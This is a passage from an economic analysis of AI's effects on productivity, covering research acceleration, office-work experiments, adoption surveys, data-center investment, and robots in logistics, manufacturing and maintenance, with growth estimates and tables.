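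These are scenarios, and nobody has yet observed computer scientists producing twice as much useful research because of AI. The first scenario also assumes that scientists use AI wherever it could help, but actual use is very uneven. Computer scientists are 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 percent of the scientific sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

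Even the upper figure, a fifteenfold rise in computer science output, would be equivalent to only about 60 percent more researchers worldwide if nothing else changed. At the elasticities above, that would eventually raise economic output by 6 to 15 percent. The true effect would probably be smaller, since so many extra projects in one field would run into diminishing returns. The main exception is research that improves AI itself.

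Many scientists expect more than the first scenario. In a survey of researchers who actively use AI, about 40 percent thought models would conduct entire research projects without human direction by 2030.

### What scientists gain now

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, 15 million interactions with Gemini and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

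A researcher who finishes a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours is about 21 percent more productive. If every researcher gained that much and the rest of the research process kept up, economic output would eventually rise by 2 to 6 percent. That is comparable to some task-based estimates of AI's gains through ordinary work, though the full increase would take decades.

AI had made analysis and writing faster, so experiments and checking became the slowest steps. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, considerable time spent checking what AI produced, and a shift toward safer questions. Hall (2026) likewise reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less with lab work than with desk work.

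A backlog of untested ideas limits the value of new ones. A laboratory that can test 100 hypotheses a year gains little when its list grows from 200 to 2,000, unless AI can also pick out the best ones. If it can, the same 100 experiments may yield more discoveries.

OpenAI has similar evidence from more than half a million messages. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific use of ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of its answers, for example by asking for corrections, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. In an accompanying survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who sign up for such a plan are likely to be unusually enthusiastic about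 AI.

Delays outside the laboratory matter too. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the real limits in biomedical research are physical, institutional and human. Getting a grant funded, for instance, takes 12 to 18 months. Grant writing is one of the six tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought AI could do, but finishing an application in a day instead of a month doesn't make the committee decide any faster, and the committee may take longer if everyone applies more often.

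### More papers, but perhaps less new in each

Publication counts are the easiest measure of scientific output. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so AI probably didn't cause the whole difference in publication counts.

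More papers also don't necessarily mean faster science. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) distinguishes a surge in the number of papers from improvements in each paper, such as more results, more original ideas or findings that others can reproduce. A field could publish three times as many papers by splitting the same results into smaller pieces.

Agents that work mostly by themselves seem to have a similar weakness. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories found that they produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance, and that their work was less novel than people's.

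Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that competition could also push companies toward small improvements, even if AI became good at original work. In their model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, so firms at first attempt more radical inventions. But AI helps their rivals too. Once it does a large enough share of research, new inventions can replace old ones so quickly that a radical invention no longer earns enough to justify the risk, and firms turn to small improvements. Total growth may still rise, because these improvements come more often.

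### From a result to economic output

Research agents have had their clearest successes in fields where almost all the work is thinking, as Jones's model would predict. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run.

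HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it, so companies had nothing to replace. The benefit is that they won't spend years installing a standard weaker than they thought. That could easily be worth more than $100,000, but GDP statistics don't record avoided losses.

In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. Its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The proof checker Lean has certified the proof and human experts have worked through it, so it needs no further testing. The theorem shows that, for yes-or-no questions about data, a quantum computer can't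 get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. Researchers now know not to look for such savings, but the theorem doesn't lead directly to a product and has no measurable effect on economic output.

Materials have a more obvious route to the economy, but it is much longer. Google DeepMind's GNoME is a specialized model, not a general research agent. It learned from known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. In his lecture, Jones compares research to a corridor of closed doors and says GNoME labeled many of them. Someone still has to make each promising material, measure its properties and find a use for it. A manufacturer then has to produce it cheaply in large quantities, which may require a new factory. At that stage, the gain depends as much on investment and ordinary labor as on the original prediction.

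There is good evidence that the predictions from AlphaFold, the company's protein-structure system, changed what biologists study. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hill and Stein, who found that basic research increased on proteins whose structures had previously been unknown, compared with proteins whose structures were already known. This research may or may not lead to treatments.

According to Jones, researchers developing a cancer drug still have to find a compound that disrupts the disease strongly enough without serious side effects, then test it in cells, in animals and finally in people. He expects AlphaFold to help, but not to make cancer drug discovery ten times faster.

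Anthropic has started its own drug program, which targets neglected diseases. R&D World reports that the company wants to gain experience and credibility with the drug makers that buy its scientific software, and that it hasn't said what it would do with promising candidates. Any candidate would need the same tests in cells, animals and people. Because conventional drug companies see little profit in these diseases, even a successful drug might add far more to people's health than to measured output.

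## Experiments and usage data from office work

Outside the AI labs, people use AI most widely for ordinary office work, so offices provide the best evidence so far on the production channel. Experiments often find large gains on single tasks, but these gains are still hard to see in economy-wide figures.

### What the experiments found

*Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, was one of the first large studies of generative AI in a real workplace. The economists followed 5,179 customer support agents at a software company that was introducing a tool to suggest replies during customer chats. Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. With the tool, agents resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices resolved 34 percent more, while the most experienced and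 skilled agents gained almost nothing.

The tool based its suggestions on the habits of the company's best agents, so it mainly helped beginners catch up, and this kind of gain stops once they have caught up.

Later experiments have mostly involved programmers. In a paper published in 2026, Cui and colleagues combined three randomized trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, and newer employees gained the most. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, so the results are for old tools.

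A smaller trial by METR in 2025 found instead that AI slowed programmers down. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Those tasks took them 19 percent longer. They knew the projects so well that AI could add little, and they had to check and correct what it wrote. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

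METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported signs of a speed-up, but the new estimate was unreliable because many developers were by then unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI.

METR's programmers were sure that AI had made them faster, and they were mistaken, which is a good reason to distrust surveys. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 regular Claude users to records of how they used it. Of these users, 86 percent reported gains in speed, 82 percent in the scope of their work and 69 percent in its quality. These reports may still be accurate.

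Measured output is better evidence. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts as agents spread. Individual employees also produced more after they adopted new tools. But the tools were not assigned at random, and fast-growing demand for AI would have raised sales per representative anyway.

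### Why a faster task adds less to a firm's output

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing reports. AI cuts the writing to 4 hours, a saving of 60 percent. Checking the result takes 2 hours, so the net saving is 4 hours, or 10 percent of the week. If the analyst spends those hours as productively as the rest, output rises by about 11 percent. But if every report has to wait for a manager who has no spare time, output doesn't rise.

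Employees spend more of their week checking agents' work as agents do more of it. By August, agents at Anthropic were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents, which also takes time. Output per employee would have risen sevenfold if an hour of an agent's running time were worth an hour of a person's work, but employees estimate only a fourfold rise, and even that is probably too high.

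*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, points out that experiments usually measure single tasks, such as how fast a programmer writes code. A company that writes code 26 percent faster still has to decide what to build, test it and sell it. To use AI across whole workflows, the company also has to connect it to its own systems. This is often expensive, and outsiders can't easily measure it.

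Time savings can also come with lower quality. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that quality can stagnate or worsen when people use AI on tasks beyond its abilities or rely on it too much.

### Agents on tasks from a paid job

Benchmarks have a similar problem. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations, designed with help from hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI's explanation is that benchmark tasks have to be tidy enough to score quickly, while real work is messier.

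An Epoch AI employee gave agents three computer tasks that the organization's staff are paid to do, and forecast when an agent would do each one well enough for its output to be worth using.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for the GATE model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
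| Write an article from supplied data | After about 40 comments, still easier to rewrite from scratch | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with made-up footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The copying is dull clerical work that takes a person about two hours, and the agents were worst at it. One agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. A firm that has to watch for such mistakes saves less than the full two hours, even when the agent gets everything right.

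The test was small, with one judge who spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task, and it is old by the standards of the field. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks. The test also counts half-finished jobs as failures, though they can still save someone an hour.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Census Bureau data for late 2025 show that 18 percent of US firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, since large firms are more likely to use it. The most thorough recent review of such figures is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November but based mostly on work completed in June. A Chinese news report on the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), gives the paper's Census survey figure as about 20 percent of firms.

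Other surveys put the figure at 58 to 78 percent. They differ in wording, samples and how they weight large firms. The Census Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks, which leaves out firms that use AI only occasionally.

Surveys of workers suggest that more than 40 percent of US workers used AI in their jobs by early 2026, but only about 10 percent used it every day. Firms tend to use it in a few functions, such as IT, marketing, finance and human resources.

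Firms still make relatively little use of AI in research and development, according to the same Chinese report. This is surprising, because nearly half of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use AI every day. Those scientists may have been unusually keen on AI, and many firms do little research. But if companies really are slow to use AI in research, the research channel has barely begun to operate outside universities and AI labs.

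### How much of the use is research

eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that scientific tasks rose from 6 percent of Claude use at the start of 2025 to over 7 percent by August. That is about twice research's share of US GDP, though some of the conversations probably came from students. Anthropic sorts conversations by task, not by the user's job, so a chemist's emails count as office work. In the June survey, managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up 4 percent of sessions.

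Computing and mathematical work is a much larger category, at roughly 30 percent of Claude use, and it includes both research and ordinary work. A programmer repairing a bank's payment system, which is ordinary work, may send Claude nearly the same requests as one writing code to train a new AI model, which is research.

People outside software engineering also use coding agents. Anthropic found that, on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeed nearly as often as software engineers. Over seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people increasingly used it to run software, analyze data and write documents. An accountant, for example, might use it to analyze a year's invoices, which is accounting work rather than software engineering.

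Researchers' use of AI can also resemble office work. *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that data analysis accounts for 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of their Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6 percent of their working time. Scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

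The next table adds different fractions of computing work to the 7 percent for science. The estimates are rough because the science figure dates from August 2025 and the computing figure from the spring of 2026. The last column assumes that research conversations use twice as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as other conversations, which is about the ratio Anthropic found between tasks from the best-paid third of occupations and those from the worst-paid third.

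| What counts as research | Share of Claude use | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science only | 7% | 13% |
| Science and a tenth of computing | 10% | 18% |
| Science and half of computing | 22% | 36% |
| Science and all computing | 37% | 54% |

If customers paid by the token, the last column would also show research's share of revenue. Many pay a fixed subscription, so the revenue shares could be quite different. Still, research makes up less than half of the total under every definition except the broadest, which counts every routine software repair as research. So far, the data fit Erdil and Barnett's prediction that most AI revenue will come from outside research.

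Claude is also unusually popular with programmers. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues found that about 4 percent of consumer messages to ChatGPT were about programming and more than 70 percent were unrelated to work. Research therefore probably makes up a smaller share of overall consumer AI use than of Claude use.

Revenue figures leave out some of the heaviest research use, because AI companies don't bill themselves for the AI their own researchers use. A thousand researchers at such a company, using AI at the median rate that OpenAI reported for October, would use about $600 million of it a year at list prices.

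### Why data centers raise GDP before AI does

Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on total productivity and employment have been small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute most of the increase to causes that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting gains are likely.

The clearest evidence they cite of an effect on jobs is a study that found a 16 percent fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. Companies mostly seem to have hired fewer people rather than laid off existing staff. These occupations make up a limited share of all jobs, so the effect on total employment is hard to see.

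AI has had a much more visible effect on investment. A new data center counts toward GDP during construction, and it adds the same amount that year whether its chips are later used to design medicines or sit idle. So a construction boom can raise GDP without any firm becoming more productive through AI.

Even this effect is smaller than the sums invested. When an American company buys an imported chip, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it again as an import, so it leaves GDP unchanged. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates the result with the Federal Reserve's main economic model:

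1. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend.
2. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending went to imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for American producers.
3. In the model, the extra demand also leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing. The overall effect is a GDP about 0.3 percent higher and an unemployment rate about 0.1 points lower.
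4. Rising share prices make households wealthier, so they spend more. Including this raises the GDP effect to about 0.6 percent.

Carollo and colleagues estimate the import share at about half, which would double the direct addition to about 0.65 percent of GDP. Furman's calculation leaves out any productivity gain from AI, so the 0.6 percent comes entirely from higher spending. Furman sees early signs of such a gain but calls them debatable and not large.

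Sales of AI services to businesses aren't proof of higher productivity either. If a bank pays $1 million for AI and produces the same output as before, the AI company adds $1 million to GDP and the bank adds $1 million less because its costs have risen.

National accounts have no separate entry for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared industries in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity, lower use of inputs and a shift toward younger, less educated workers. These findings are very tentative because they depend on the model's specification, and the shift toward younger workers fits poorly with the drop in young people's employment in exposed occupations.

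Two other comparisons found no clear effect of AI in productivity figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no link across the whole economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two particular uses. Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but those industries had already been growing faster.

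### Slow diffusion or low value

The small total effect could mean that AI is valuable but few people use it much yet, or that AI is less useful in most jobs than experiments suggest.

By a rough calculation, AI should raise productivity only slightly at present levels of use. If the 10 percent of workers who use AI every day save a tenth of their time, and the 30 percent who use it less often save 2 percent, together they save 1.6 percent of all hours worked. Multiplying by labor's 60 percent share of income gives a rise in TFP of about 1 percent, or a little under 0.3 points a year between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and mid-2026. If half of the saved time went into checking or longer breaks, the gain would be about 0.14 points a year. In 2024, US labor productivity growth was more than a point above its long-run average, so either gain would be hard to detect.

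A valuable tool in light use would therefore look about the same in the data as a mediocre one in wider use. Productivity gains from earlier technologies of this kind arrived years after the investment, which is a reason to wait before judging AI's effect. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also says that such gains take time and meet frictions.

But light use may be a sign of low value. About three quarters of the people who use AI at work don't use it every day, even though it is cheap and easy to try. Some of them may lack training or permission. Others may have tried it on their main tasks and found that checking the results took as long as doing the work themselves.

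Slow diffusion still seems the better explanation overall. Large randomized trials found gains even with the tools of 2022 and 2023, and agents can now do far more. But the evidence is strongest for programming and customer support, and low value could still be the explanation for many other jobs.

Better data could separate the economic effects of automating routine work from those of research agents. The basic questions in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) are how many firms and workers use AI and what they use it for. A yes or no from each firm isn't enough. Researchers would need to follow the same firms for several years and record how much each employee uses AI, which tasks it does, how long people spend checking its work, and what the firm produces.

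If slow diffusion is the main cause, firms that use AI heavily should outperform similar firms that use it less, and the total effect should grow as other firms use it more. Heavy users should gain little if low value is the main cause, and many firms should cut back their use after a trial. Firms that adopt AI first are often already better run, so the most convincing data would come from companies that introduce it in one office before another. Repeating the same randomized trial every year would show whether the tools are becoming more useful or just more widely used.

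Such data should also record which departments use AI, because gains from AI in accounting should appear in the same firm within a year or two, while gains from AI in research may take a decade and go largely to other firms. Even a careful comparison of firms could therefore miss most of the gains from research.

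## Deployment in logistics, manufacturing and maintenance

AI does far less of the economy's physical work than of its office work, and most estimates of its effects leave physical work out. The 2030 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues contain no robots. Official statistics have a similar gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* in August 2026. They combine five sets of ratings and usage data, most of which cover only language models. A welder's "low" exposure therefore means that a chatbot can't do much of the job, though a robot might do more.

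### Counting three fields once

Transport and warehousing produced 3.3 percent of US GDP in mid-2025, according to *Value Added by Industry* in the Federal Reserve's FRED database. Manufacturing produced 9.5 percent, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturing in the United States*. Thomas's *U.S. Production* gives 10.0 percent, measured in 2017 prices. Transport and warehousing had 4.2 percent of US jobs in 2024 and manufacturing had 8.1 percent, according to BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation*.

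Maintenance is an occupation rather than a sector, so GDP statistics have no entry for it. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 6.1 million installation, maintenance and repair workers, or 3.9 percent of employees. Some of them, such as mechanics who look after a factory's conveyor belts, are also manufacturing employees, so adding this figure to manufacturing employment would count them twice.

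Counting only repair firms would miss most of these workers. The industry that repairs commercial and industrial machinery employed 234,100 people in 2023, according to BLS's *NAICS 811300*, while 541,000 people across all industries install and maintain industrial machinery. The largest employers of repair workers in 2019 were car repair shops, building equipment contractors, real estate firms and car dealers, according to BLS's *Installation, maintenance, and repair occupations had employment of 5.7 million* (2020).

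The best available national count of repair workers in manufacturing is 690,310, from about 2007, reported in the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *Manufacturing (31-33)*. If the number is still similar, about 5.4 million repair workers work outside manufacturing. At their average wage of $63,320, and with benefits at 30 percent of total compensation, they cost employers about 1.6 percent of GDP.

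| Field | Counted by | Share of GDP | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and warehousing | Sector | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Manufacturing | Sector | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Repair work outside manufacturing | Occupation | about 1.6% | about 3.5% |
| Total | | about 14% | about 16% |

The totals are slightly too high, because the last field still includes mechanics who work for airlines, railways and trucking companies.

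These three fields make up less than half of physical work. According to BLS occupational data, another 20.6 percent of employment is in food preparation (8.8 percent), healthcare support (4.8 percent), construction and mining (4.1 percent), and cleaning and groundskeeping (2.9 percent). Robots have made less progress in most of these occupations.

### Warehouse robots

Amazon has the largest known fleet of warehouse robots. In mid-2025 it announced that it had deployed one million of them across more than 300 sites. Most carry shelves or carts to workers, who pick out the items. Amazon also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' routes, and said it would cut their travel time by 10 percent. The effect on total cost must be much smaller. If moving goods by robot made up 5 percent of a warehouse's costs, a 10 percent saving there would lower the total by half a percent.

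In internal documents that Karen Weise described in the New York Times in October 2025, Amazon estimated that its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which uses about a thousand robots, employed a quarter fewer people than it would have needed without automation. That means about a third more output per worker. The company expected to need only half as many people there once more robots arrived. Across the US, its robotics team hoped to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people by 2027 and to save about 30 cents on each item. Amazon responded that the documents gave an incomplete picture.

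The Shreveport figure is Amazon's own comparison of a real warehouse with a hypothetical one. Some of the labor also shifts to maintenance and engineering, where Amazon says the site needs 30 percent more people than its older warehouses do.

Independent figures show no surge in productivity so far. The annual changes in BLS's *Transportation and Warehousing* imply that output per hour in the whole sector was about 1 percent lower in 2024 than in 2020. This doesn't prove that robots are ineffective, since the sector includes airlines and delivery vans, and the pandemic disrupted both. BLS counted about 409,000 warehouse and storage jobs in 1990 and more than 1.8 million in 2023, as online shopping created warehouse work much faster than machines removed it.

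### Driverless trucks

In spring 2025 Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in self-driving trucks that use cameras, radar and laser sensors. Within weeks, at the request of the truck maker Paccar, it put a person back in the driver's seat, but only to observe. By October Aurora had reported 100,000 driverless miles.

A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so over those six months Aurora's system did the work of about two drivers. American transport and warehousing companies employ 1.19 million heavy-truck drivers. Even if Aurora's mileage grew a hundredfold, its system would replace fewer than one in five thousand of them.

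Removing the driver would save up to 41 percent of the cost of running a truck, before the operator pays for sensors, software and people to monitor the trucks. Heavy truck drivers in the sector earn an average of $61,530 a year, or about $92,500 with benefits, which is 93 cents a mile. The American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking industry group, put the full cost of running a truck at $2.26 a mile in 2024.

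Federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a long break. A driverless truck that ran for 20 hours a day could move about 80 percent more freight, so a trucking company would need fewer trucks as well as fewer drivers. Aurora's mileage is evidence that its system works on particular highways, but it gives little indication of how much of this saving is left after the extra costs.

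### Factory robots and a humanoid at BMW

Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, only about 34,000 of them in the US, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most industrial robots weld, paint or lift parts by repeating a programmed motion, so engineers arrange the production line to deliver every part in the same position. AI lets a robot use cameras to find a part that has shifted, or learn a new movement from examples.

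Humanoid robots are designed to work in places built for people. In one of the best-documented trials, at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a robot from the startup Figure lifted sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. In November 2025 Figure reported that, over 11 months at the plant, its robot had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded 90,000 parts and helped build 30,000 cars.

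That is an average of 72 parts an hour, over less than two thirds of the hours a full-time employee works in a year. Figure said the forearm broke more often than any other part. The trial went beyond a laboratory demonstration because the parts went into cars that BMW sold. Establishing a productivity gain would require comparing the cost of each part loaded with the cost of using a person or a conventional robot arm.

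Overall manufacturing productivity has grown little lately. BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) reports that output per hour rose in only 39 of 80 manufacturing industries in 2025. Deloitte estimates that manufacturing productivity has risen about 42 percent since 2000, with nearly all of the increase coming by 2010. Factories kept installing robots after 2010, so older kinds of robots were evidently not enough to keep productivity growing.

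### Predicting failures and guiding repairs

AI for maintenance mostly takes one of two forms. Predictive systems monitor a machine's vibration, temperature or power use, learn what is normal, and warn when the readings change. Repair assistants search manuals and past repair records, then suggest the likely cause of a fault to a technician, who still does the repair by hand.

BMW's factory in Regensburg, Germany, uses a predictive maintenance system on its conveyors. It relies on data the equipment already records, such as fluctuations in power use, so it needs no extra sensors. BMW said in 2023 that the system prevents about 500 minutes of disruption a year in vehicle assembly. If the line runs 16 hours a day for 240 days, 500 minutes is 0.2 percent of its running time. That could be worth millions of dollars to a large car plant, but it is a small gain in output.

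Siemens reported in March 2025 that early users of its repair assistant software spent an average of 25 percent less time on reactive maintenance (repairs after a breakdown). At that rate, a technician who spends 40 percent of the week on such repairs would save 10 percent of all working hours. Siemens sells the software, and early users may not be typical.

False alarms can make predictive maintenance cost more than it saves. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 machines will fail this year. A system that catches 80 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy machines sends technicians to 65 machines, of which only 16 would have failed. At $500 each, the inspections cost $32,500. That is worth spending to prevent 16 breakdowns that would cost $20,000 each, but not if they would cost $1,000 each.

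Even an organization with a lot of equipment can find it hard to establish whether predictive maintenance works. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2022 that the military services had made limited progress with it and didn't consistently track its results.

Predicting failures also suits only some repair work. The 541,000 people who install and maintain industrial machinery are 9 percent of repair workers. Another 705,000 are car mechanics and 410,000 work on heating and cooling systems. A heating and cooling technician may get a warning that a rooftop compressor is failing, but still has to climb up and replace it.

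### What earlier robots did to productivity and jobs

Economists have measured the effects of earlier industrial robots far more carefully than those of AI-driven ones. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, around 15 percent of the total. They found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work.

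Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo got a much bleaker result for the United States. They compared local labor markets whose industries were more or less suited to robots. A local boom or slump might itself affect how many robots firms buy, so they used the spread of robots in European industries to predict adoption in America. Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, summarizes the results for 1990 to 2007:

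- Each extra robot led to three fewer manufacturing jobs in an exposed area, relative to other areas.
- One more robot per thousand workers lowered local wages by 0.7 percent, again relative to other areas.
- The same increase raised national GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

The US added roughly one robot per thousand workers from 1993 to 2007, so the last figure implies a gain of about 0.3 percent over that period. Graetz and Michaels' estimate adds up to about 5 percent over the same years. Part of the gap may be real, since many of the countries they studied used robots more heavily than the US did. But industries that bought many robots may also have been improving in other ways, and a comparison across industries could wrongly attribute those improvements to robots. The smaller figure seems safer to use for the US.

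Restrepo also reports a broader estimate that includes software and computer-controlled machine tools. Between 1980 and 2016, automation displaced the average American worker from 15 percent of their initial tasks, and workers who hadn't been to college from 25 percent. If it cut the cost of each automated task by 30 percent, it raised TFP by 4 percent in total, or about 0.11 percentage points a year, roughly a seventh of TFP growth since the late 1980s. The same calculation gives a larger rise in GDP, 20 percent, because automation also draws in much new capital.

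Restrepo concludes that new ideas are the ultimate source of TFP growth and that automating existing work "can only take us so far", which supports the research side of the dispute. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, most TFP growth after 1950 disappears if machines take over no new tasks. The two results are compatible because Restrepo counts only the saving from replacing a worker with a machine as a gain from automation, while Jones and Tonetti also count later improvements to the machine. A robot that replaces a welder in 1985 and becomes twice as fast by 2005 adds to productivity both times, and the second gain comes partly from research.

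These studies offer some guidance on AI-driven machines. They show that productivity gains can be small even when certain workers are severely affected, and that the gains come slowly. But they can't establish how many tasks the new machines will take on. The robots of the 1990s worked mainly in car plants and other factories, where everything stayed in its place. A robot that could handle unfamiliar objects might work in a warehouse, a hotel or a hospital. Because the studies compare local areas, they also miss benefits that spread across the country, such as cheaper cars.

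### From three fields to the whole economy

By Hulten's theorem, the gain from automation equals a field's share of output times the share of its costs affected, the diffusion and the saving. For transport and warehousing, official figures provide much of the calculation:

1. The sector's 6.6 million employees work 38.4 hours a week and cost $49.04 an hour with benefits, or about $646 billion a year. ALFRED's *Value Added by Industry*, another Federal Reserve series, puts the sector's output at $1,055 billion a year in early 2026. Labor is therefore about 61 percent of its costs.
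2. If drivers, loaders, pickers and sorters receive two thirds of the pay, machines could affect about 40 percent of costs.
3. Assume that machines do a quarter of this work after ten years.
4. Assume that they save 40 percent of the cost of that work, after paying for themselves.

0.033 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.0013

The gain is 0.13 percent over a decade. Diffusion is the least certain input, because driverless freight and humanoid robots have barely begun to spread. The next table varies diffusion for all three fields and keeps the saving at 40 percent. The share of costs that machines could affect is set at 23 percent in manufacturing (about half of the sector's labor costs) and 50 percent in repair work outside manufacturing.

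| Field | 5% diffusion | 25% diffusion | 75% diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and warehousing | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.40% |
| Manufacturing | 0.04% | 0.22% | 0.66% |
| Repair work outside manufacturing | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| Total rise in TFP | 0.09% | 0.43% | 1.3% |

The highest total is fifteen times the lowest. The middle case is somewhat below Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent for AI that works with language and images, and the highest is twice his estimate. If machines did all of the affected work and saved 90 percent of its cost, the gain would be only about 3.9 percent, although the theorem is unreliable for changes that large. Automating these fields alone wouldn't transform the economy. To do that, robots would also have to work in kitchens and hospitals and on building sites, or build more robots so cheaply that their number kept growing.

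The calculation leaves out the extra hours that a driverless truck can run, the output that a factory saves by avoiding a breakdown, and the investment that cheaper production attracts. Physical tasks are also likely to be weak links, so a given improvement in moving and making things is worth more once AI has made office work cheap.

A lasting rise of only 1.4 to 3.6 percent in research effort would eventually match the middle case, raising productivity by 0.43 percent, if the elasticity is between 0.12 and 0.3. This would probably take decades, whereas a warehouse robot saves money in its first year of reliable work.

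### What sets the pace

The price of a machine matters less than how much work it does. Suppose a robot costs $150,000 to install and $30,000 a year to maintain, and works at half a person's speed. A transport or warehouse worker costs about $98,000 for a 2,000-hour year, so on one shift the robot does $49,000 worth of work a year and takes almost eight years to pay for itself. On two shifts, with the same upkeep, it takes just over two years. Cheap robots will therefore probably spread first in places that run day and night.

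A robot also has to work without constant help. At 72 parts an hour and a 99 percent success rate, it would fail about once every 83 minutes. Someone could easily fix those failures for a single robot, but twenty robots would need help about 14 times an hour, and on a connected line each failure might stop everything downstream.

Safety rules were written for machines with a person nearby. US regulations require a driver whose truck has stopped on a highway to put warning devices on the road within ten minutes, and a driverless truck has nobody to do it. In late 2024, regulators refused Aurora's request to use flashing lights on the cab instead, but they granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. Humanoid robots also pose a safety problem because a robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone when its power is cut, whereas an ordinary robot arm stops. Companies have mostly kept humanoids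 away from people for this reason, which removes part of the advantage of a robot that can work where people do.

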